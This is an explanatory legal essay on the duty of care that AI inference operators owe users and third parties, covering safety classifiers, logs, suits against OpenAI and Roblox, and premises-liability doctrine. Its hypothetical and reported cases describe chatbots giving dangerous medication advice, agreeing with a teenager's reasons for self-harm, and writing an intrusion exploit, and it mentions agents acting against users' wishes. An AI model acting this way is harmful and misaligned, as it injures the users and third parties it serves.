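# The Duty of Care That AI Inference Service Operators Owe Users and Third Parties

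## Hosted model services and the law of negligence

Most people who use large AI models do so over the internet, with the model running on servers in a data centre. *Inference* means running a trained model to produce an answer, and an inference service operator ("operator") is a company that does this for others on servers it controls. Some operators are also the developer, the company that trained the model. OpenAI, for example, trains and runs the models behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. Other operators run models that somebody else trained.

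People harmed through such a service, or their families, have begun to sue, often for negligence. A person or company is liable for negligence if it owed a duty of care and caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. In the United States, judges developed most of this law case by case and state by state, with branches for particular settings. One branch, premises liability, covers people harmed on property that someone else controls, such as a shop or a hotel. Although almost none of those judges had computers in mind, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that judge-made law will largely govern advanced AI until legislatures regulate it more heavily, and that negligence, its most general and flexible part, should have the largest role.

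### One request, from account to log

Suppose a man with a bad back finds that the usual dose of his painkiller has stopped working, and he asks a chat app how many tablets he can take in a day.

When a user signs up for an account, the operator collects an email address or phone number, details of his device and network, whatever birth date he enters, and perhaps a payment card. The operator can limit or close the account. However, it cannot easily tell whether the birth date is true or whether it has banned him before under another email address, though a matching card or device would strongly suggest the latter.

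The service then joins his question to a system prompt, a block of instructions that users normally do not see. These might include keeping a friendly tone or recommending a pharmacist whenever someone asks about doses. The operator can rewrite the prompt in minutes, and the change reaches every user at once. Many apps also add earlier messages and notes saved from old conversations. If the man mentioned liver trouble in March, that information may be included with a question he asks in June.

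The next safeguard is a safety classifier, a program that scans requests or answers and flags or blocks dangerous ones. An input classifier typically scores each message for categories such as self-harm or violence. The operator chooses the categories, the score that triggers a response, and the response itself, such as a refusal, a helpline number, or referral to a human reviewer. A lower threshold catches more dangerous messages but also more harmless ones from people such as nurses and crime novelists. A question about painkillers would probably pass, since thousands of people ask such questions every day for ordinary reasons.

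The operator chooses which model and version writes the answer, and a developer can retrain its own model, but nobody can look up why a model produced a particular sentence. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as saying that ordinary software does what a programmer specifically told it to do and generative AI does not. A plaintiff can therefore seldom point to a faulty line of code, and has to find fault with the model's training, its testing or the checks around it.

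A second classifier can scan the answer, often as the words appear, and cut it off. Because this classifier sees the answer, it has more information than the input classifier, which matters when a harmless question gets a dangerous reply. It also uses computing power and adds a little delay, which is the usual argument for running a lighter version or none.

Last, the service logs the question, answer, classifier scores, time and account. The operator decides how long to keep the log and who may read it, and some business customers negotiate terms under which the operator keeps nothing. How much of the remaining logs people read is in dispute. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a suit in which two users allege that outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without consent. These logs set operators apart from other defendants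 in injury cases, who rarely have a verbatim record of what led up to the harm.

### Who controls which step

A company that offers its own consumer chat app controls all of these steps, which makes it the simplest operator to sue.

Many operators also sell access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a hosted model. The customer, which might be a hospital or a game studio, writes the system prompt and signs up the users. The operator still processes every prompt and response, but it identifies the customer by a key and may not know who the individual users are. It can run its classifiers, enforce its terms of use and revoke the key.

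A reseller buys API access and sells it on, often offering several companies' models through one interface. It runs no models on its own servers, so it is not an operator, although it may owe duties of its own. Traffic from thousands of people the operator does not know can arrive under a single API key. If one of them is dangerous, disabling the key cuts off all the others too, so the operator may reasonably prefer to press the reseller to identify that customer.

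The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. A company that hosts such a model did not train it and may know little about how the developer tested it. But the host controls the accounts, default prompt, classifiers and logs, and it can retrain the model, which may make it safer or less safe. If sued, the host can argue that it did not cause the harm because the user would have quickly found the same model elsewhere. That argument would not obviously succeed where the user did in fact use the host's service.

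### The four elements

A plaintiff has to establish duty, breach, causation and damage, and loses if any one of them is missing.

A duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a person. The judge decides whether the duty exists, and the decision covers a whole class of situations. A defendant can therefore raise the question at the start of a case by filing a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers whether they would amount to a claim. If the judge finds that an operator owed no duty, the operator may never have to defend its safeguards before a jury.

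Breach means failing to use reasonable care, and juries usually decide whether it occurred. A 2024 ruling about Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, treated duty and breach as separate questions. Families sued because minors had gambled away Robux, the platform's currency, at virtual casinos run by third parties. Roblox argued that the casinos were hard to detect, and the families replied that finding them would be fairly easy. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Roblox's Motion to Dismiss*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Roblox owed a duty of reasonable care but expressly left open what that care would require.

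To establish breach more easily, some plaintiffs invoke negligence per se, a doctrine under which a court treats the breach of a safety statute as a breach of the duty of care. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, finds this theory in four of the first eight suits that plaintiffs moved to coordinate against OpenAI in California. All four rely on the state's criminal ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Ramakrishnan proposes that judges let a plaintiff reach the jury without further proof of breach where a model behaves much as a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong would, or clearly defeats legitimate expectations of safety. The proposal responds to a real difficulty, since no one can say much about why a model produced a given sentence, but it is not current law.

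A plaintiff must show that the breach caused the harm, and in cases against operators the evidence often comes from conversation logs. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that his decline followed a pattern that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped". OpenAI cites the same conversations in its defense. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described risk factors dating back years before he used it. Neither point decides the case, because the number of referrals does not show what the other messages contained, and California courts generally instruct juries to consider whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so earlier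 risk factors do not by themselves rule out the chatbot as a cause.

Damage is easy to show when someone has died or suffered a bodily injury. Courts are much warier of negligence claims for lost money alone, or for distress without physical harm. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty to cover these harms when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

### Making a danger and failing to stop one

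An operator's duty of care depends largely on whether the plaintiff complains of something the operator did or something it failed to do. Lawyers call creating or increasing a risk *misfeasance* and failing to protect someone from a risk one did not create *nonfeasance*. People and companies generally owe reasonable care in what they do, but they generally have no duty to rescue strangers. The main exception is a special relationship, such as that between innkeeper and guest, which creates a duty to protect.

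The leading California case is *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, which the state's Supreme Court decided in 2021. Three athletes whose coach had sexually abused them as teenagers sued the sport's national governing body and the US Olympic Committee for failing to protect them. The court held that someone who complains of a failure to protect must first identify a special relationship or another recognised source of a duty to act. Only then does the judge weigh policy factors, including how foreseeable the harm was and the burden the duty would impose, and those factors can limit a duty but cannot create one. The case continued against the governing body, which had power over coaches, but not against the Olympic Committee.

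The *Brown* court distinguished misfeasance from nonfeasance by asking whether the defendant had created a risk or made the plaintiff's position worse. It borrowed that wording from an older case in which a highway patrol officer made a driver pull over onto the centre median, where a truck hit the car. Although someone else drove the truck, the officer had put the people in the car in danger by making the driver stop there.

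The test is hard to apply because a lawyer can redescribe nearly any act as an omission. A driver who does not brake has failed to do something, but no court would treat him as a bystander, because he was driving. An operator that fails to block a dangerous answer from its own model looks a lot like that driver. An operator that fails to call the police about a worrying user looks more like a bystander, unless its model also helped the user toward the harm.

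In the Roblox case the judge found it difficult to decide whether the alleged conduct was misfeasance or nonfeasance, but concluded that it was misfeasance. He reasoned that running a platform that malicious people use may be nonfeasance, but designing and running it in a way that increases the risk can be misfeasance. The families had alleged that Roblox built the currency, catered to minors and took a cut of each exchange. The ruling comes from a trial court, concerns only allegations and binds no other judge. Chatbot operators still have reason to worry, because Roblox faced this ruling over casinos that belonged to other people, while a chatbot's words come from the operator's own system.

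In their memorandum, which accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), the plaintiffs suing OpenAI emphasize features that the company chose to build: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, and a heightened tendency to agree with the user. OpenAI's natural answer is to dispute whether these features left users worse off, which depends on the comparison. A plaintiff may do well if the comparison is with a user who had no chatbot, but the operator has a stronger argument if the comparison is with a user who would have found the same words on a web forum.

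### Four invented cases

In the medicine case, the man with the bad back gets a confident answer that puts the daily limit far above the safe one. He follows it, and his liver fails. He is an adult, he used the operator's own consumer app, and a line under the text box warned him that the chatbot can make mistakes. Real suits closely resemble this case. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes parents who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping their daughter alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says that bad advice made him put off care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. The medicine case is the clearest misfeasance of the four invented cases because the model itself generated the dangerous advice.

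The underage case concerns a 15-year-old girl who signed up for a consumer app with a false birth date that made her appear to be 19. Over four months, her conversations turn from homework to self-harm. The chatbot sometimes suggests a helpline, but it also agrees with her reasons for self-harm and keeps the conversation going, and she injures herself badly. The input classifier flags eleven of her messages, but no person looks at them. Her lawyers could plead both kinds of fault, a design that drew her in and a failure to act on the flags. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced a negligence suit against OpenAI over the death of a 15-year-old.

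In the banned-user case, a reviewer reads a man's violent messages, and the operator closes his account but tells nobody outside the company. Two weeks later he opens a second account on the same phone with a new email address, and a month after that he attacks a stranger who has never used the service. The operator's nonfeasance argument is strongest in this case. A real dispute, however, shows how much an operator can control. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April 2026 a San Francisco judge kept an alleged stalker's account shut and ordered OpenAI to give his chat logs to the lawyers of the woman who feared him. OpenAI said it had suspended the account the day it first learned of the situation.

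The reseller case involves no bodily injury. A reseller's customer uses an operator's API to find a weakness in the network of a twelve-person accounting firm, write a program that exploits it and break in. The firm loses two weeks of work and pays for repairs. The requests reach the operator under the reseller's key, with nothing to identify the customer. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses eight state complaints against OpenAI that also raise computer crime, but they concern "rogue" AI agents that act against the user's wishes, whereas the customer here got what he wanted.

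### The litigation so far

Courts have decided very little of this in cases about ChatGPT, and none seems to have ruled on duty by 7 December 2026. On 3 February 2026 the Superior Court of California coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (JCCP 5431), the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", and halted all challenges to the pleadings until a trial judge took charge. Tech Justice Law expects four suits filed on 14 October to join them, Bernard and Hendrix report. That same day the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety, so their suits could end without settling what care an operator owes. Florida had sued in June, and Texas has also sued, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI,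 Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The nearest ruling on duty came in 2025, when a Florida federal court let negligence claims over another company's chatbot go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. On 13 April 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide, but he was deciding only whether a parallel state case should hold it up, according to Hagens Berman, the plaintiff's law firm. OpenAI has since asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University on the ground that it had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. On 7 December 2026 it made a similar argument about the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in British Columbia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

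## Whether an online service can be treated as premises

OpenAI's argument over the Florida State shooting relies on the general rule that nobody has to protect strangers. An occupier, the person or company that controls a property, usually cannot rely on that rule for dangers on the property itself. A hotel owner, for example, has to take reasonable care to protect guests from a stair that another guest broke, and sometimes from an attack by another guest. If a court treated a chatbot service as a kind of property, the operator would owe its users some protection, and the parties would argue about how much.

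A historian and a law professor, Putnam and Martin (2025), in *Everything New is Old Again*, want courts to extend premises liability to online spaces, and they set out what a plaintiff has to prove. The defendant owned or controlled the premises. It knew or should have known about a hazard, and it neither fixed the hazard nor warned visitors. The hazard then caused a severe, direct and predictable injury. (Courts do not generally insist on "severe", and people do sue over sprained wrists.)

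Control matters more than ownership here. A supermarket that rents its building is responsible for a puddle in an aisle, and the landlord usually is not. The supermarket's staff can find the puddle and mop it up or close the aisle, while a customer can only walk around it if she notices it in time.

### Kline and the unlocked door

The D.C. Circuit extended this reasoning from hazards such as puddles to criminal attacks in *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Ave. Apartment Corp* (1970). When Sarah Kline moved into the Washington building of about 585 apartments in October 1959, a doorman stood at the main entrance day and night, and an employee at the lobby desk could see everyone who used the elevators. Attendants watched the entrance beside the garage, and staff locked the other side door at nine in the evening. By the middle of 1966 the doorman was gone, the desk was often empty, the garage entrance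 was mostly unguarded, and the other side door often stayed unlocked all night. Intruders were robbing and assaulting tenants in the hallways more and more often, and Kline had urged the landlord to secure the building. In November 1966 an intruder attacked and robbed her just outside her apartment, two months after a similar attack on another woman in the same hallway.

The trial judge held that a landlord has no duty to protect tenants from criminals. The appeals court reversed, mainly because only the landlord could protect the shared parts of the building. A tenant can put a heavier lock on her own door, but she cannot guard the garage, staff the lobby or lock the street entrance, and the police do not patrol private corridors. The court found the same pattern in the older duties of innkeepers, hospitals, schools and railways. In each, one person gives up some ability to protect himself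 by submitting to another's control, so the one in control must take reasonable care to protect him from attacks that can reasonably be anticipated.

The *Kline* court limited this duty. The landlord was "no insurer of his tenants' safety, but he certainly is no bystander". He owed the duty because he knew of repeated crimes in the part of the building that he alone controlled and had every reason to expect more. A New Jersey court had refused to impose such a duty, reasoning that everyone can foresee crime anywhere, so every shopkeeper and motorist would need guards. The *Kline* court replied that this confused what is possible with what is probable.

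The court required the level of protection that the landlord himself had provided in 1959. He had to keep roughly the same degree of security but not the same staff, since an intercom and an automatic lock might replace a doorman. An operator that replaced a strict self-harm classifier with a cheaper and weaker one would be in a similar but better position, because Kline could see the doorman when she signed her lease, whereas users cannot see a classifier and may never have relied on it.

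Courts in other states did not all follow *Kline*. Some accepted its negligence reasoning but rejected its alternative theory, that the lease itself contained an implied promise of protection. Others refused to make landlords liable at all. *Kline* is good evidence of why control creates a duty, but weaker evidence of how courts in any particular state would rule.

### The case for virtual premises

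Putnam and Martin write about harm between users in shared virtual worlds such as Roblox and Meta's Horizon Worlds, especially the sexual exploitation of children. They argue that a "veil of scale" hides the offenders. Anyone can quickly open and abandon a free account under a false name, leaving nobody for the victim to sue or the police to arrest. That leaves the company, and their argument for holding it responsible rests on four claims.

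The company controls the virtual world. It builds the world, decides how strangers meet there, and can change the rules or remove people. A user can leave or block someone but cannot redesign the world.

The company running a platform also knows far more about its dangers than visitors do. Even specialist researchers can see almost nothing of how often harm occurs there, and ordinary users see less. Putnam and Martin would therefore hold the company responsible, as an occupier is, for dangers that a reasonable inspection would have found as well as those it knew about. If it were liable only for known dangers, it would have a reason not to look for others. Putnam and Martin cite Arturo Bejar, an engineering director who left Facebook in 2015, returned in 2019 and found that the company had dismantled safety and reporting structures at Instagram. They also cite outside researchers who found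 minors on 66 of 100 five-minute visits to Horizon Worlds in 2021, when Meta nominally barred anyone under 18. Meta could have learned this too, since the visits took only a little over eight hours in total.

The company invites users in and profits from their presence. Putnam and Martin think this makes its relationship with them most like that of an innkeeper with guests. If a California court agreed, the plaintiff would have the special relationship that courts look for under *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*.

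Finally, the company can prevent the harm most cheaply. Economists who study injury law call such a party the "cheapest cost avoider" and would place the cost of accidents on it, which gives it a reason to spend money on prevention until prevention costs more than the harm. Putnam and Martin rely for this point on the passage in *Kline* about police who cannot patrol private hallways. They add that lawsuits work better than detailed regulation when a regulator knows much less about the risks than the company.

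Under this proposal, a plaintiff would still have to show that the harm was foreseeable and that a reasonable, affordable measure would have reduced it. A company that matched its industry's safety practice would usually win.

### The British version

In Britain, a similar comparison led to a statute. Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law, and William Perrin, a former official who helped create the communications regulator Ofcom, began proposing a duty of care for social media in early 2018. They told a parliamentary committee that social networks should be seen as a public place, like an office, a bar or a theme park. Woods and Perrin (2019) argue more fully in *Online harm reduction* that everything that happens on such a service results from the company's decisions about software, terms of service and how much to spend on enforcing those terms. They conclude that the company should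 be responsible for the space as a property owner would be.

Their remedy differs from an American lawsuit. A regulator would measure a harm, require the company to reduce it, measure again, and impose large fines if the company did not cooperate. Injured people would have no right to sue for breach of the duty. The duty would also protect people who did not use the service, and it would cover emotional harm, threats to national security and damage to democracy as well as bodily injury.

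By March 2019, committees of both Houses of Parliament, the children's charity NSPCC and the Labour Party had endorsed a statutory duty of care. The government proposed one in its Online Harms White Paper that April, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, with Ofcom as the regulator. By then, specific duties, chiefly about illegal content and the protection of children, had replaced the single broad duty. The Act as passed dealt mainly with search engines and services where users share material with each other, so a chatbot that answers only its own user did not fit it well.

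The Act is weak evidence that a judge would treat a website as premises. Parliament can create a duty because it thinks one is needed, so the comparisons to a bar and a theme park only had to persuade politicians. An American judge who wants to reach the same result has to explain why existing law on the duties of property owners applies to a website.

### Testing the comparison

Graham Smith, an English internet lawyer, answered Woods and Perrin in a 2018 post that the media law blog Inforrm republished. He accepts that a platform has something in common with a public place. But an occupier's duties in English law concern bodily injury and damage to property, and they cover what people do on the premises, not what they say. A theme park, for example, has to maintain its rides but does not have to check what visitors say to each other.

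Smith points out that English courts have imposed only a limited duty even when one visitor physically attacks another. In *Everett v Comojo*, a guest at a members' club stabbed two others. The Court of Appeal held that the club owed its guests a duty of care but had not breached it, because nothing had suggested that the man was about to turn violent. The club did not have to search people at the door, though a club with a history of weapons might have to. In *Cunningham v Reading Football Club*, fans broke lumps of concrete off decaying terraces and threw them, injuring a policeman. The club was liable because fans had done the same thing at the same ground less than four months earlier and it had done nothing to make a repeat harder.

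This answer is strong against the broad list of harms that Woods and Perrin proposed, but weaker for an operator, because liver failure in the medicine case and self-injury in the underage case are ordinary bodily harms. More importantly, Smith objects to treating users' posts as if the platform had produced them, which he compares to equating sparks from a locomotive with the passengers' conversation. A chatbot's answer is much closer to the sparks. He also says that English law already imposes a duty on people who make incorrect statements on which others rely, and that this duty has nothing to do with occupying land.

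Another of his worries does carry over. A duty to prevent psychological harm from words requires a company to predict how unknown people will react, and the more cautious it is, the more legitimate speech it will suppress. An operator knows more about its user than a platform knows about its readers, because it has the conversation so far, but it may still be unable to tell a nurse from a suicidal teenager when both ask the same question in the same words.

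The federal court for the Western District of Texas considered the premises argument in *Doe v. MySpace, Inc.* (2007). A 13-year-old girl had joined MySpace by claiming to be 18. The next year, a 19-year-old man contacted her there and she gave him her phone number. After several weeks of calls, they met and he sexually assaulted her. Her mother argued that MySpace, like the owner of a building, should have protected the girl from foreseeable crimes, since it knew of earlier assaults by its users. The judge dismissed the negligence claims under Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. He also held that MySpace owed no duty under Texas law, and declined to extend premises cases to the internet.

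His best reason is that MySpace did not control the place where the assault happened. The assault took place offline, after telephone calls, whereas Kline was attacked in her landlord's hallway. The plaintiff in the banned-user case would face the same objection, because the operator controls the account but not the street. The objection is much weaker in the medicine case, because although the man took the tablets at home, he received the dangerous answer inside the service. Similarly, a restaurant that serves bad oysters does not escape liability because the customer falls ill at home.

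The least persuasive part of the ruling is the judge's view that the case against a duty was particularly strong because MySpace was free. A shop owes care to people who browse without buying because it hopes to profit from having them there, and the operator of a free website that sells advertising has much the same reason to want visitors. Still, Putnam and Martin's premise about profit cannot support a duty alone, because telephone companies also profit from their customers but do not have to protect them from each other.

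The ruling also uses the telephone comparison, which bears on what the company knows. The judge quoted a 2003 decision, *Doe v. GTE*, about a web host whose customers had posted secretly filmed videos of athletes in a locker room. The appeals court there said that a landlord, a phone company, a delivery service and a web host could all find out, at some expense, what their customers were doing, but that state law did not require them to. That reasoning suits a company that carries messages without reading them, but an operator's classifier scores messages as part of the normal service. In the underage case it had flagged eleven messages, so the company had already done the work of finding out, although nobody there looked at them.

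The judge said that checking the age of every applicant would stop MySpace's business "in its tracks", though the family's lawyer had told him that inexpensive age-verification software existed. This disagreement about the cost of a safeguard seems to concern breach more than whether any duty exists. But the judge's general position exposes a gap in the argument that a party owes a duty because it can easily prevent harm. American law generally does not require a strong swimmer to save a drowning stranger, even if he is the person best placed to do so. Ease of prevention is a reason for a duty once some relationship exists, and *Kline* also involved a lease, known crimes and a hallway under the landlord's exclusive control.

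The family raised its premises argument again on appeal, but in *Doe v. MySpace Inc* (2008) the Fifth Circuit affirmed the dismissal on Section 230 alone. The refusal to treat a website as "virtual premises" is therefore only one trial judge's alternative ground for the dismissal. It is a warning to plaintiffs, but other courts are free to disagree with it.

### A duty without land

*Colvin v. Roblox Corporation*, a March 2024 Northern District of California decision about virtual casinos, suggests that plaintiffs may not need to compare an online service to premises. Judge Vince Chhabria treated creating and managing a platform as an activity like any other, which Roblox had to carry out with reasonable care, so he did not need to find an innkeeper, a guest or a building. He followed a state trial court that had reached the same conclusion about social media companies.

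The March ruling was easy to reach, because Roblox had not addressed the policy factors that can justify an exception to the general duty. Eric Goldman, a law professor and prominent defender of Section 230, cautioned on his blog that it is hard to draw many lessons from a ruling made before the company has had a chance to explain itself. Roblox did argue the policy factors in its next motion, and in September it lost again. It said it could not police millions of accounts for gambling on other companies' websites. The judge answered that, according to the complaint, Roblox already monitored the relevant transactions, could spot a user who repeatedly bought the same item from the same seller, and disabled accounts used for illegal purposes.

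In a footnote to that ruling, the Northern District of California judge described three ways to analyze a platform. A court can treat running it as conduct and apply ordinary negligence, treat the platform as a product, or compare the company to a landowner, who must take active steps to make land safe or warn of hidden dangers. The judge wrote that "perhaps" companies that create and run "virtual land" have similar obligations, at least while they continue to operate and control it. He did not decide the point because the families had already established a duty under ordinary negligence.

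The law firm Jones Walker's *Roblox Pairs Down Complaint, but Still Faces Class-Action Suit* predicts that Roblox would have a harder time if a court chose the product or the landowner approach. That is probably right about the landowner approach, but the firm's phrase "a heightened standard" could mislead, because the *Kline* court insisted that the standard for a landlord is still reasonable care. Treating the service as land would add a duty to look for dangers and do something about them, including dangers that other people created. A plaintiff who complains only of a failure to act may badly need that duty, though it adds little if the plaintiff can already show that the company increased the risk.

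The same judge later made a comparison to a building himself. In deciding at the end of October 2025 whether Roblox had broken various gambling laws, he compared it to a hotel that knows a guest is running an illegal poker game in one of the rooms and lets it continue because it is good for business. Courthouse News' *Roblox dodges lawsuit claims over in-game currency gambling* (2025) quotes the passage and reports that he dismissed the negligence claims. MLex's *Roblox wins dismissal of US child-gaming lawsuit* (2025) specifies that these were claims of negligence per se, which depended on those gambling laws. The suit continued, and the parties were still disputing evidence in March 2026, according to Mealey's *Roblox Plaintiff Didn't Waive Mental Health Records Privilege, Magistrate Says* (2026).

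The hotel comparison helped Roblox on the gambling laws, because a hotel that tolerates a poker game is not running one. It would hurt Roblox on the question of duty, because premises liability is meant to apply to a hotel that knows of a danger to its guests and ignores it. The comparison also fits poorly with the judge's 2024 view that Roblox's own design had increased the risk.

In December 2025, the judge refused to dismiss the claims against the man who had created one of the casinos, including a claim for negligence. The Northern District of California suit was by then called *De Ridder v. Roblox Corporation*, though court records also list it as *Soucek v. Roblox*. The claims did not require comparing the casino's website to a building, because its creator was running the games that took the children's money.

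### Condition, visitor or activity

Premises law distinguishes between a *condition* of the property and an *activity* that the occupier carries out on it, which helps answer whether a chatbot operator is more like the hotel or the person running the poker game. The Texas Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Keetch v. Kroger* in 1992. A customer slipped in a supermarket's flower department, where an employee had earlier sprayed the plants. The spraying had ended before she arrived, so her injury came from a condition, the wet floor. If the spray itself had hit her in the eye, her claim would have been about an activity.

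In Texas, a plaintiff injured by a condition on the premises must show that the occupier knew or should have known about it, while an activity is judged by ordinary negligence. Putnam and Martin mention both lines of cases and expressly leave open which of them suits virtual worlds. That is reasonable for their purposes, since the harm they care about comes from other users. The distinction matters a good deal for a chatbot because there is usually no other user.

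A bad answer resembles the result of running a badly maintained machine more than it resembles a wet floor. The floor is already wet when the customer steps on it, but the sentence that harms a man with a bad back does not exist until he asks his question and the operator's computers produce it for him. Calling the answer a condition still has some merit, because a model that tends to overstate painkiller doses has that fault before he opens the app, and the operator can test for the fault, correct it or put up a warning. An operator might even welcome this label, because it could then argue that with millions of possible questions it had no way of knowing about this particular fault.

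An operator could instead compare the model to an independent visitor, since nobody can predict exactly what it will write and much of its output derives from other people's writing. However, the law is reluctant to blame an occupier for a visitor's crime partly because the victim can sue the visitor and the police can arrest him, and neither is possible with a model. The court in *Kline* also said that an occupier is not normally liable for sudden and unexpected violence, provided that the attacker is not his own employee. A model is not legally an employee, but it works for the operator and serves the operator's customers under the operator's instructions, so it would look more like hotel staff than a guest.

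An answer is therefore best described as the operator's own activity, because the operator runs the model each time a request arrives and chooses the system prompt and safety checks. Ordinary negligence then applies directly, much as it did to Roblox's management of its platform. The plaintiff in the medicine case does not need to argue that the app is premises, and he would do better not to, since a Texas court might then require him to prove that the operator knew of the fault.

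Part of the underage case also concerns activity, because the chatbot agreed with the girl's reasons for hurting herself. Other parts look more like a condition. The sign-up page accepted a false birth date and no one was assigned to read flagged messages, much like a building with a side door left unlocked overnight and an unstaffed lobby desk. Her lawyers could plead both. Premises cases would help them most with the arrangements around the model, where the complaint is that the company failed to do something.

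Comparing the service to premises helps little in the reseller case. The model wrote the program that broke into the accounting firm's network, so the firm has an activity to complain of, and it was never a visitor to the service. Its losses are also financial, whereas occupiers are usually liable for bodily injury and property damage.

A plaintiff most needs premises law in the banned-user case if the chatbot did nothing to encourage the attack. She can then allege only that the operator knew the man was dangerous, let him back in through an unguarded entrance and told no one. That sounds much like *Kline*, but the landlord there was liable for an attack in his own hallway, and the operator's lawyers would argue, as MySpace's did, that this attack happened somewhere else.

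## Who counts as the occupier and who as a visitor

Sarah Kline had only one landlord to sue over the hallway, but a hosted model may have a developer, an operator, a reseller and an app company behind it, and after an injury each can argue that another should have prevented it. Judges in premises cases settle such disputes by deciding who controlled the premises. In many states, the care owed also depends on why the injured person was there.

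### Control and the absent agent

American judges often turn to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of injury law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and professors. Courts can choose whether to adopt it. Section 49 defines a possessor, the American word for an occupier, as a person who occupies land and controls it, so ownership alone is not enough. If nobody does both, the possessor is whoever has the right to occupy and control the land immediately. If nobody has that right, the last person to occupy and control the land still counts as the possessor.

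In *DeSousa v. Iowa Realty Co., Inc* (2022), a woman slipped on an icy driveway while visiting a vacant house she was thinking of buying. The sellers' agent had approved the visit but was not there. The Iowa Supreme Court held that his firm owed her no duty, because someone who merely lets visitors in does not possess the property. The sellers could have told the agent to cancel all viewings until they had cleared the ice, but he had no power to keep the sellers out. The majority added that agents would otherwise have to inspect every listed house and would pass on the cost. It saw little gain in this, since the owners already owe a duty and carry insurance.

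Justice Appel, dissenting, would have assessed control separately for each hazard, so a firm with authority to clear the ice could be a possessor of the ice even though it had no right to alter the house. His approach suits hosted models better than the majority's because control over a hosted model is divided in this way. A dissent is not binding, but the majority also cited decisions from other states that hold agents responsible while they are showing a house in person.

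### Several occupiers at once

English judges had accepted shared control long before, in the House of Lords' *Wheat v. E Lacon & Co Ltd* (1966). A brewery owned the Golfer's Arms, a pub in Great Yarmouth, and employed a manager, Mr Richardson, who lived upstairs with his wife. She took in paying summer guests with the brewery's permission. One evening in 1958 a guest, Mr Wheat, fell down the back stairs and died. The handrail stopped above the third step from the bottom, and the bulb at the top of the stairs was missing.

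According to Lord Denning, an occupier is anyone with enough control over premises that he ought to realise his carelessness could injure a lawful visitor. Control need not be exclusive, and each occupier's duty depends on how much control he has. Lord Denning considered the brewery and both Richardsons to be occupiers of the upper floor. The brewery had to see that the structure, including the handrail and the lighting system, was reasonably safe. The Richardsons had to deal with daily matters such as switching on the lights, and to tell the brewery if they realised that the handrail was dangerous. Mr Wheat's widow still lost, because nobody had had reason to think the handrail dangerous and, Lord Denning inferred, a stranger had taken the bulb shortly before the fall.

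### The hosting chain

A developer that serves its own model through its own app is plainly the occupier. Renting servers from a cloud company does not make that company an occupier of the service. Lord Denning explained that English judges regarded a landlord who let a whole building as giving up control of it, while one who let individual flats kept control of the shared stairs and roof. A cloud company that rents out bare machines similarly keeps control of the data centre, the power and the network, but it does not choose the model or check its answers.

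Some cloud companies operate models that another company trained. In 2025 Microsoft offered OpenAI's models on its own Azure servers, as a service separate from OpenAI's, with its own content filters and abuse monitoring. Microsoft was the operator of that service, although people often call the arrangement reselling. OpenAI had trained the models, but it did not process requests sent to Azure and could not shut out a dangerous customer.

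The developer of an open-weight model resembles a landlord who has let a whole building, which makes the host the occupier. Occupiers are responsible for dangers that other people created, so the host cannot avoid liability on the ground that someone else created the model's faults. Comparing a service to premises is therefore worse for a host than for a developer, which is responsible for its own conduct anyway.

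The host's best defense is that it chose the model carefully. Under the *Occupiers' Liability Act 1957*, which governs visitors in England and Wales, an occupier is not normally liable for a contractor's faulty building work if it hired the contractor sensibly and took reasonable steps to check the contractor's competence and the finished job. By analogy, a host would have a good defense if it picked a well-documented model from an established laboratory and ran its own tests, but not if it installed a modified copy from an anonymous uploader. The rule in California is stricter. According to the treatise *California Premises Liability Law 2015*, a landowner's duty there is generally "nondelegable", so hiring someone else to perform it does not remove it. Under that rule, an operator that paid an outside firm to review flagged messages could not put all the blame on the firm.

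An app built on an API is the closest parallel to the Golfer's Arms. The operator, like the brewery, is responsible for the structure, which here means the model and the safety classifiers that run on every request. The app company handles day-to-day matters, above all noticing when one of its users is in trouble. A hospital knows that its users are patients, and a game studio may know that most of its players are twelve. The operator cannot tell either of these things from an API key. If the hospital notices that the model overstates doses, it should tell the operator, just as the Richardsons should have reported a dangerous handrail.

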